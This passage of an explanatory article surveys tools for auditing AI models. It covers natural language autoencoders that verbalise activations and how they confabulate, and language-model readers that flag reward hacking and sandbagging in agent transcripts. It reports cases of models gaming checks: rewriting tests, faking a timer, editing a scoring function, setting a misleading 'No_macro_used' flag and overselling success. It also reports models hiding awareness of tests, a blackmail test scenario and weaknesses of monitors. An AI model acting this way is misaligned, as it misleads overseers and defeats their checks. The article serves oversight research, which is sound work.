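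Training minimises the average of this distance over many activations and explanations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar{h}$. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

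If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.50 = 0.70$. The NLAs in the study reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because the model has never received one of its own late activations as input. Training therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at random points and lists the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. For example, a passage about a political purge in Korea in 1519 stops at "Annals of the Joseon", and Claude's summary mentions the unfinished name of the dynasty and the formal style of a historical chronicle. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the FVE is typically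 0.3 to 0.4.

The summaries serve as a kind of label, but they are guesses, because Claude sees only the passage and not the activation. Only the next stage, reinforcement learning, needs no labels. The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and each receives a reward of $-\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$. If four explanations have errors of 0.12, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.20, training makes the first two more likely and the last one less likely. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations at the same time. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from moving far from its warm-started version, which helps keep the text readable.

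The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, and the researchers consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### What the reward does not require

The loss doesn't require an explanation to be true or even readable. The verbaliser could write gibberish, as long as the reconstructor had learned to decode it. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

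Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French, then giving the results to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the gap did not widen during training, so the reconstructor was probably not relying on particular words or their order. Cutting an explanation to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but it also removed information.

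A code based on meaning would survive these tests. If the verbaliser and its reconstructor had come to use weddings as a signal for Tuesdays, a French translation would still mention a wedding. A reconstructor that had not learned their code should do worse on such text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the scores from the verbaliser's own reconstructor with those from an independent one.

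The verbaliser could also get a high reward by copying the passage. It can't fit all of a long passage into 500 tokens, but a short excerpt may be enough. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. This is within the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report for their finished NLAs, although the figures are not directly comparable because the target was Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than Opus. Much of an NLA's score might therefore come from text inversion, which is already a problem with oracles.

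Explanations can also be false and still score well. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA whose warm start used entirely implausible statements instead of Claude's summaries. It reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as ordinary NLAs, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the objective makes this result expected. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, and a false sentence can carry that information as well as a true one.

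Chalnev independently developed a closely related method. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method's explanations were enough to find the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear classifiers were still better at sorting the same activations into categories.

The reward can also fail to credit true information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that for activations of length 1, the lowest average error a reconstructor can reach after reading $z$ is

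$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the mean of the activations compatible with $z$. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The explanation "north or east" lowers the best possible error from 2 to about 0.59. "East or west" rules out just as many directions, but the two that remain cancel out, so the mean is zero and the error stays at 2. The verbaliser gains nothing by writing it, however useful it might be to an auditor.

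Lek and colleagues therefore give their reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text. If the noisy copy points roughly north-east and the text is "east or west", the reconstructor can infer that the right direction is east, so the verbaliser earns a reward for that text. Their version, Flow-NLA, still doesn't reward truth directly, but it kept most of the gains in useful information on three open models, and its false claims and writing faults increased less during training.

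### Findings from Claude and how the researchers checked them

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript with a Russian answer, the explanations described the user as a Russian speaker even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They also searched for language names in the explanations of five such transcripts, each with an answer in a different language. The name of the answer's language appeared long before the answer itself, and other foreign languages hardly appeared.

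The model seemed to settle on a language from very little evidence, so the researchers suspected its training data. They found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess a user's "real" language from small cues. These examples are stronger evidence than the explanations, because anyone with access to the data can confirm them.

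In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had already worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that answer instead of the tool's.

The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. A feature for "ends with 91" was active on the original problem and influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but it is much less relevant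 to whether the model meant to deceive.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked how much the NLA had contributed to these discoveries in *Would this change your answer?*. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without the NLA's explanations, and asked for the five most likely causes. For the arithmetic case, both models named the published cause as their first guess in all ten attempts. For the language switching, the published cause was among the first three guesses in all ten attempts with one model and in six out of ten with the other. An auditor could therefore have got the same suggestions without an NLA. But a list of guesses doesn't show which one is right, and the early mentions of Russian did give the researchers a reason to look at the training data.

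Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested some explanations by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The intervention worked only about half the time.

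The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not include an instruction to do so. This is good evidence that the explanation captured something the model was using. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

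The NLA explanations of one training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview are harder to check. The model was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The explanations describe this as a way to mislead whoever was grading the task. The script shows that the variable's value is wrong, but the claim that the model intended to mislead rests on the NLA and on how suspicious the variable looks.

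### Signs that a model suspects a test

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it as a test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also suspect one without mentioning it. In one test, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but the NLA's explanation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

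To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. A grader model then checked the explanations for references to a test. They flagged a transcript if the grader found a reference in at least one explanation. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

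On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The 5% threshold is based on ordinary coding sessions used as controls, where the NLA flagged 2 of 50 (4%). Both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, 16% on a test for destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. The 16% and 26% results are clearly above the control rate, but results just over 5% are less convincing because 2 flags out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 14%.

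Nobody can observe directly whether the model believes it is in a test, so the researchers checked whether the measurement changed when the belief should change:

| Manipulation | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare evaluations with real use | More flags on evaluations | Low rates on real use, higher rates on most evaluations |
| Push the activations towards or away from "this is a test" | More or fewer flags | The rate moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations tried |
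| Rewrite prompts to be more realistic | Fewer flags | Equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within noise |

The comparison with real use and the rewritten prompts both change the text, so a verbaliser that only described the text's style would pass both tests. Changing the activations directly is a better test because the prompt stays the same. It shows that the NLA can detect the idea of a test when researchers strengthen that idea in the activations. It doesn't show that recognising a benchmark's format changes how a model behaves.

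The researchers acknowledge that the percentages are not calibrated. The percentages depend on how many tokens the NLA reads. If false flags occurred independently at each token, a 4% rate with 50 tokens would become about 34% with 500. An auditor can compare two evaluations measured in the same way, but a figure of 26% does not show that the model suspected a test in 26% of runs.

The NLA can also miss suspicion that the model states in writing. On the blackmail test, it flagged suspicion in fewer transcripts than the model expressed it in. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens often missed the relevant passage. But even the explanations of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention a test. A low rate of flagged transcripts is therefore poor evidence that a model believed the scenario was real.

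### Telling true claims from false ones

NLAs confabulate a great deal. In the couplet example, the explanations mentioned a request to fix a poem and a line about a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt. To study these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model split the explanations into claims and check each one against the passage. They looked for signs that could help an auditor decide which claims to believe.

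The most useful sign of whether a claim is true is how specific it is. Claims about a passage's theme, such as "content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records" for a passage on Korean history, were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Even the false claims were usually related to the passage. For instance, the NLA wrongly described the text as mentioning a particular royal chronicle, but the text was about Korean historical records.

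The researchers also generated explanations for the last ten tokens of each text, and found that claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared at only one. But as with an oracle's repeated answers, agreement doesn't rule out a systematic mistake, because the same verbaliser describes all the tokens and their activations are similar.

An auditor can't reliably tell whether a single claim is true by deleting it and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes, because the results were too noisy. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting a false claim on a related subject worsened it more than deleting one on an unrelated subject, so the reconstructor also uses plausible falsehoods.

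Lek and colleagues measured confabulation in the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the explanations were either contradicted by the passage or not supported by it. Yet a language model given only the explanation picked the passage's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. In one example, the passage gives Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicates that the text is about someone's real name, but gives that name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. An auditor could learn the passage's theme from this explanation, but not the name.

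The figure of 76% to 93% may slightly overstate the problem. Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the passage does not state or imply it. An NLA's explanations also describe what the model predicts will come next, so a correct statement about those predictions could count as unsupported.

The two studies disagree about whether further training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. The studies used different models and different definitions of a false claim, which may explain the disagreement. Neither study found that better reconstruction made the explanations more truthful.

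All these checks test claims about the input text, which an auditor could verify by reading it. The claims that would matter most in an audit concern the target model's beliefs and intentions. Nobody has measured how often the verbaliser gets those wrong, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be more accurate about them. Anthropic advises looking for themes in the explanations and confirming a finding by independent methods before fully trusting it.

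### Tests closer to an audit

Reconstruction scores and tests about the input text are weak evidence of whether an NLA would help with an audit, so Bazzani and Mossing built three tests that resemble an auditor's questions. All three use Qwen3-8B as the target model.

**Latent knowledge.** The NLA explains Qwen's activations on blog posts, old books and English essays, and a judge model uses the explanations to infer the blogger's age group, the book's historical period or the essay writer's native language. Qwen itself answered these questions more accurately from the explanations than from the text, with almost all of the 32 wordings tried. Its activations apparently contain information that is missing from its answers when it is asked directly. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. An auditor with access to a stronger model may not need the NLA for this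 task, but a stronger model may not exist if the target is a frontier model.

The hint influence test gives Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the right answer, then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. If Qwen chooses the marked wrong answer, it may have followed the mark or made the same mistake without its help. To find out which, the researchers remove the mark and ask again. A judge then has to decide which case it was, using the NLA's explanation of the activation at the last mark.

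In the fabrication test, Qwen has to look something up with a broken tool, and the researchers keep the runs in which it invents a result without admitting it. The judge checks the explanations for signs that Qwen internally represents the result as false, such as a reference to "mock license records". Only about 1% of explanations from honest transcripts showed such signs. The test's results varied greatly between training runs, so the researchers did not use it to compare different kinds of NLA.

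Bazzani and Mossing also made four changes to the training method:

- The verbaliser receives activations from 28 layers at the chosen token instead of one. This helps with information that is clearer in earlier layers, such as the secret words of some of the models in the Taboo test.
- It also receives a learned summary of the activations at earlier tokens. This mainly improved the dating of books.
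- For the last 50 rounds of training, a judge model rewards true claims and penalises false ones.
- The verbaliser learns to read the average of the activations over as many as 256 tokens, which makes it cheaper to cover a long transcript.

An NLA with the first three changes beat the ordinary one on most tests. The judge's reward made claims about the text much more accurate, but when the researchers applied it throughout training, the explanations became vague. This made them harder to catch in an error but also less informative. For a text about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the judge throughout described an academic event "likely" in a "university setting".

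Averaging activations over more tokens weakens some signals and makes others easier to detect. The secret word in a Taboo model is strongest at the start of the model's reply, so averaging over more tokens dilutes it. Signs of fabrication appear throughout the invented passage, so averaging over a wider window detects them more often, until the window extends beyond the passage. An auditor who uses wide windows to scan long transcripts with less compute may therefore find sustained dishonesty but miss a brief sign of something else.

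Longer training did not always help. Every score improved greatly in the first 100 rounds. From then until round 500, recovery of secret words kept improving and the scores for hint influence and the blogger's age hardly changed, but scores fell for the historical period of books and the method Qwen used to solve a maths problem without writing its working. Reconstruction improved throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that, with further training, the verbaliser replaces information useful to an auditor with details that help the reconstructor more. An auditor who trains an NLA should therefore save versions along the way and use tests like these, rather than the FVE, to choose between them.

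### Predicting the effect of a change to the prompt

An explanation of a behaviour should help an auditor predict when it will occur. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one, Gemma-3-27B read code containing a function `randomNum(max, min)` and, in 26 of 30 responses, gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. After an investigating agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names were causing the mistake.

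The researchers collected 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts, each with a measured effect. About half changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and the rest changed it by at most 15. A predictor model read the transcript and estimated whether a given edit would make a difference. It could also use an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE up to five times, and each use of the NLA could provide explanations for up to 32 tokens. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

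| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. More tool calls, more tokens and better prompts did not change the result, which also held for a second target model.

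The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the part of the prompt under test and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. They included the causal link for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Opus, the predictor, tended to treat a missing link as evidence that the edit would have no effect. With the explanations, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that made no difference and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did.

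Some explanations misled the predictor. In one transcript, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The NLA's explanations were about famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of one. But "xqc" was actually the default value in another tool's description, and Gemma stopped using it when the researchers changed that default. The predictor had correctly identified the source when it was given only the transcript.

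Agents with NLAs have done better at investigating models with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted behaviour often produces content in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as a secret word, which is easy to notice when the NLA mentions it. A natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, so the NLA's mention of it does not stand out. Success on models with planted behaviours may therefore exaggerate how much an NLA would help with ordinary models.

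The test covers only behaviours whose causes an auditor can find by editing the prompt, so the auditor doesn't need an NLA to explain them. Karvonen and colleagues' investigating agent ran 10 to 15 such edits per behaviour and wrote up the results for one to two dollars. Auditors have mostly used NLAs for questions that are harder to settle with a clean edit, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so.

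## Having a model read transcripts and flag the ones a person should see

An NLA needs too much computation to explain every token of a long transcript, but any capable language model can read the transcript's text. An auditor can have a model read a whole collection and flag transcripts for a particular kind of misconduct, then read only the flagged ones. But when that misconduct is rare, most of the flags are false.

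### From a definition to a list of flags

The auditor first has to define the misconduct. METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of labelled transcripts from an organisation that tests AI agents, comes with prompts for two behaviours. In reward hacking, an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task. Its prompt includes examples, such as rewriting a test to make it easier to pass, and exclusions, such as adding new tests. In sandbagging, an agent deliberately performs worse than it could, which excludes failures caused by a lack of ability.

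These definitions still did not reliably separate sandbagging from reward hacking. When METR added runs with other kinds of misbehaviour to its test, the readers sometimes flagged one as the other. METR thinks more specific prompts could reduce these errors.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a more detailed definition to study 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for Transluce. One behaviour was overselling success. For example, an agent announced that it had converted a set of tests but had deleted one it failed to convert. The reader had to decide whether each transcript contained the behaviour, whether this was a tough call, and whether the case was severe. A case was severe if the misconduct was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into production.

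In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a model wrote the first draft of this definition from a short description and some annotated transcripts, and the researchers rewrote parts of it by hand. They then tried the definition on 100 random runs, spot-checked the severe flags, compared the results with a small set of transcripts they had labelled themselves, and revised it again. After several rounds, they had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, look for reasons to reject each severe flag.

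Once the definition is ready, the reader scores every transcript. METR cut its transcripts into chunks and repeated the first five messages in each chunk, so that every chunk showed what the task was. The reader gave each chunk a score from 0 (definitely no misconduct) to 10 (definitely misconduct), with a reason. METR also tried taking several yes-or-no votes per transcript, but this cost much more and worked no better.

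Longer transcripts have more chunks, and the reader can wrongly flag any of them. Suppose the reader wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless chunks, and one flagged chunk is enough to flag the whole transcript. If the errors are independent, the reader will flag about 5% of harmless transcripts with ten chunks and about 39% of those with a hundred. A false-positive rate measured on short transcripts is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on long ones.

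The auditor then chooses the score at which a transcript counts as flagged by running the reader on transcripts that people have judged harmless and checking how many it flags at each threshold. METR estimated that its staff could review about 5% of runs during an evaluation, so it used the threshold that wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts. The auditor may have few thresholds to choose from, because METR's readers rarely gave scores other than 0 and 10.

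Finally, people read the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the others.

### What the readers caught in METR's transcripts

METR was already using models to read transcripts in its evaluations but had no labelled cases to test them on, so it built MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts, including all those labelled as misconduct and 1,014 labelled harmless. METR presumes the other 8,229 are harmless but expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, so it tested the reading models only on the reviewed transcripts.

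With the threshold set for 5% false positives, METR's best readers caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. GPT-5 was the best reader overall. When METR hid the agents' written reasoning, the readers caught less sandbagging but about as much reward hacking. This is probably because reward hacking usually leaves visible changes in the code, while an agent that fails on purpose may just look incompetent.

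The reward hacking cases all occurred without prompting, but there are only 103 of them, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. METR found these cases through suspicious scores, keyword searches and some automated reading. The test therefore excludes any reward hacking that these methods missed, which may well be harder for a reading model to notice too.

The sandbagging result is weaker evidence. METR searched its existing runs for sandbagging and found only minor signs, such as agents that gave up early. It therefore created 1,505 runs by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways, and had another model remove references to the instruction from the reasoning. The sandbagging is obvious in many of these runs. METR warns that real sandbagging might be impossible to detect in a single transcript, and that auditors should probably not rely on this kind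 of reading to catch it.

The readers also missed some obvious cases. In one run, an agent that had to speed up a program altered the clock used for scoring, which made the program seem a thousand times faster. The reader, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0, with a made-up explanation that the agent had improved the program legitimately and had not tampered with any timers. An auditor who read this explanation without the code would have been more confident in the wrong verdict.

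Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the two models from METR's study, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best models caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. All of them caught one case in which OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its work to always give a passing grade. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking but missed some subtle cases, and that detection rates for sandbagging ranged from 71% to 81%.

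The improvement on reward hacking can't be entirely due to newer models, since GPT-5 was METR's best reader too. METR ran the model without extended reasoning, which may have lowered its score. METR has also publicly released only 7,179 of the transcripts, so the two studies may not have used the same cases. A year of new models seems to have made little difference to the detection of sandbagging.

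### Eighty real cases among 5,075 flags

About 9% of the transcripts in METR's reward-hacking test were bad, as were more than half of those in its sandbagging test. An auditor's collection may contain far less misconduct. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts are bad, and the model reading them has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It flags 80 of the bad transcripts and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about one in 63 of the 5,075 flagged transcripts is bad.

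Checking the flagged transcripts at four minutes each takes 338 hours, 333 of them spent on harmless transcripts. That is still far less than the 6,667 hours needed to read every transcript at the same speed, but an auditor with only a week would leave most of the flagged ones unread.

OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%, compared with one in 63 in the example. Precision depends on how common misconduct is, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. With 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, a precision of 40% requires 4% of the transcripts to be bad, forty times the share in the example.

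A stricter threshold shortens the list but misses more bad transcripts. If it lowered the false-positive rate to 0.5% and recall to 50%, the auditor would find 50 bad transcripts among about 550 flags in 37 hours. Such a threshold may not exist, since many readers give almost no intermediate scores. The auditor could instead have a second model check the flags, as Zhang did. If the second model kept 90% of the real cases and rejected 90% of the false ones, 72 bad transcripts would remain among 572 flags, which would take 38 hours to check. This assumes the second model's mistakes are unrelated to the first's.

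Neither approach finds the 20 bad transcripts that the reader missed, and a random sample probably won't either. If the auditor reads 1,000 of the 94,925 unflagged transcripts, which takes another 67 hours, the chance of seeing any of the 20 is about 19%. Finding no bad transcripts in that sample would still be compatible with up to about 285 among the unflagged ones. METR found some of its readers' misses by other methods, so searching for suspicious scores or keywords may be a better use of those hours.

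### Estimating how common misconduct is

Hall and Thompson conclude that reading models are not yet good enough where an auditor must catch nearly every case, but that they are "extremely useful" for estimating how common misconduct is. This seems plausible, because an estimate doesn't require the auditor to know which transcripts are bad. If the false-positive rate and recall are known, the auditor can correct for the reader's mistakes. With a flag rate $f$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $\alpha$, the estimated share of bad transcripts is

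$$\hat{p} = \frac{f - \alpha}{r - \alpha}$$

In the example, $f$ is 5.075%, so the estimate is $0.075/75 = 0.1\%$, which is correct. But if the true false-positive rate were 4.9%, the same flags would give $0.175/75.1 = 0.23\%$, or 233 bad transcripts instead of 100. At 5.1%, the estimate would be below zero. An error of a tenth of a percentage point, too small to notice in a benchmark result, is as large as the share the auditor wants to measure.

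No existing test measures the false-positive rate that precisely. Even if MALT's 1,014 harmless transcripts were a perfect random sample of the auditor's harmless transcripts, a measured rate of 5% would be compatible with a true rate between about 3.7% and 6.3%. To estimate a share of 0.1% to within half its value, the auditor would need about 1.3 million harmless transcripts with reliable labels. Even if the auditor knew the rate exactly, the number of false flags among 100,000 transcripts would typically vary by about 70 through chance alone, which is too much when only 80 flags are real.

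MALT's harmless transcripts are also far from a random sample. METR's table of runs shows that 988 of the 1,014 came from Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4, and only two from OpenAI's models. The 5% rate therefore comes almost entirely from two Anthropic models, and another model's writing may trigger more or fewer false flags.

The correction works much better when misconduct is common. The table shows the estimates an auditor would get by assuming different false-positive rates for a reader whose recall is 80% and whose true false-positive rate is 5%.

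| True share of bad transcripts | Share flagged | Estimate assuming 4% | Estimate assuming 5% | Estimate assuming 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.1% | below zero |
| 2% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 11% | 13.3% | 12.2% | 11% | 9.8% |
| 39% | 34.3% | 39.8% | 39% | 38.2% |

Rates as high as those in the last two rows occur on tests meant to tempt agents into cheating. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety benchmark, the probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. A reader with a 5% false-positive rate would be good enough for differences this large.

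Zhang's figures for ordinary use are much lower. In a public collection of coding sessions, 1.9% contained severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission, and 1.8% contained severe overselling. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. A reader with a 5% false-positive rate would have wrongly flagged more than 180 of the 3,671 Transluce sessions checked for the first behaviour. Zhang's procedure found few, if any, severe cases in those sessions, so its false-positive rate for severe cases must be far lower. Most of the severe cases in the public collection are therefore probably real, provided that its sessions are no more likely to produce false flags. The figures leave out any severe cases that the reader missed.

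Auditors can also use a reader to compare two collections. If the false-positive rate and recall are the same in both, the unknown false-positive rate cancels out when the auditor subtracts one flag rate from the other. A rise from 6% to 9% would then mean that the share of bad transcripts rose by about four percentage points. This comparison would be reasonable for tracking one agent from month to month. It would be riskier for comparing two models, because a difference in writing style could change the false-positive rate. Zhang warns against comparing models on the Transluce data, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

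When misconduct is rare, the auditor can get a better estimate by reading a random sample of the flagged transcripts. In the original example, checking 500 of them would take 33 hours and find about eight real cases. Scaling eight up to all 5,075 flags and dividing by the recall gives an estimate of 0.1%, with a range of roughly 0.04% to 0.2%. This method doesn't use the false-positive rate. It does depend on recall, but less sensitively, since halving the recall only doubles the estimate. By comparison, a random sample of 500 from all the transcripts would contain no misconduct about 60% of the time.

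### Choosing the reader

Some models refuse to label transcripts. Hall and Thompson also tried two of Anthropic's newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused. A different prompt might have worked, but Hall and Thompson kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Occasional refusals could do more damage than a refusal to label any transcripts, because the worst transcripts are probably the most likely to be refused. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* describes what looks like such a case, in which a model refused to summarise another model's reasoning during a real hacking attempt. If the auditor's software records a missing score as 0, the refused transcript disappears from the list, so each refusal should count as a flag.

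The prompt also affects which reader looks best. METR used one prompt for all its readers, did little to improve it, and suspects this is why the Claude models did rather poorly. An auditor should therefore adjust the prompt for each candidate before comparing them.

A model reading transcripts may also be lenient with models that resemble it. Earlier studies found that language models rate their own answers too highly. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked whether a judge also favours other models that make the same mistakes. Nine judges read 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions and decided, without an answer key, whether each was right. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

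All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models resemble a good judge and deserve high scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). A simple explanation is that a judge misses mistakes it would make itself.

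This matters even more if the auditor uses a second reader to find what the first one missed. Suppose two readers each catch 80 of 100 bad transcripts. If their mistakes are independent, they will miss only four of the same ones, so together they find 96. If they miss 15 of the same ones, together they find only 85. Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity builds on error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong ($c_{\text{obs}}$) with how often this would happen by chance ($c_{\text{exp}}$):

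$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two independent readers would both catch 64 of the transcripts and both miss four, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.68. The readers with 15 shared misses both catch 75, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.90 and $k$ is about 0.69. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. For yes-or-no flags without probabilities, it gives the same result as this formula.

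They applied their measure to 130 models, sorted into five groups by accuracy. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this also holds for reading transcripts, replacing two model readers with more accurate ones will reduce the number of cases each one misses, but a larger share of those misses will be cases that both miss.

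That condition is very uncertain, because all of these models date from early 2025 or before and were answering exam questions, not judging conduct. The results are also correlations, so they don't prove that similarity causes the leniency. Hall and Thompson consider it an open question whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company, and have only begun to study it. Their results do suggest that GPT-5 was not noticeably lenient towards o3, which is reassuring. Nearly half of the reward hacking runs in METR's table came from OpenAI's models, mostly o3, and if GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, it can have missed only one or two of these runs. But most of the cases were clear, and a bias would be more likely to affect the doubtful ones.

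A model reading transcripts can also be biased in favour of the agent it is reviewing, whether or not the two are related. Hall and Thompson note that in METR's Hugging Face investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

A reader from a different developer than the target's is the safer choice for judging conduct, although an explainer benefits from having internals like the target's. An auditor who can use two readers should test several candidates on the same labelled transcripts and compare which cases each one misses. Two readers with 80% recall and unrelated mistakes find more together than a reader with 90% recall and a second one that catches nothing new.

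## Summarising behaviour across thousands of transcripts

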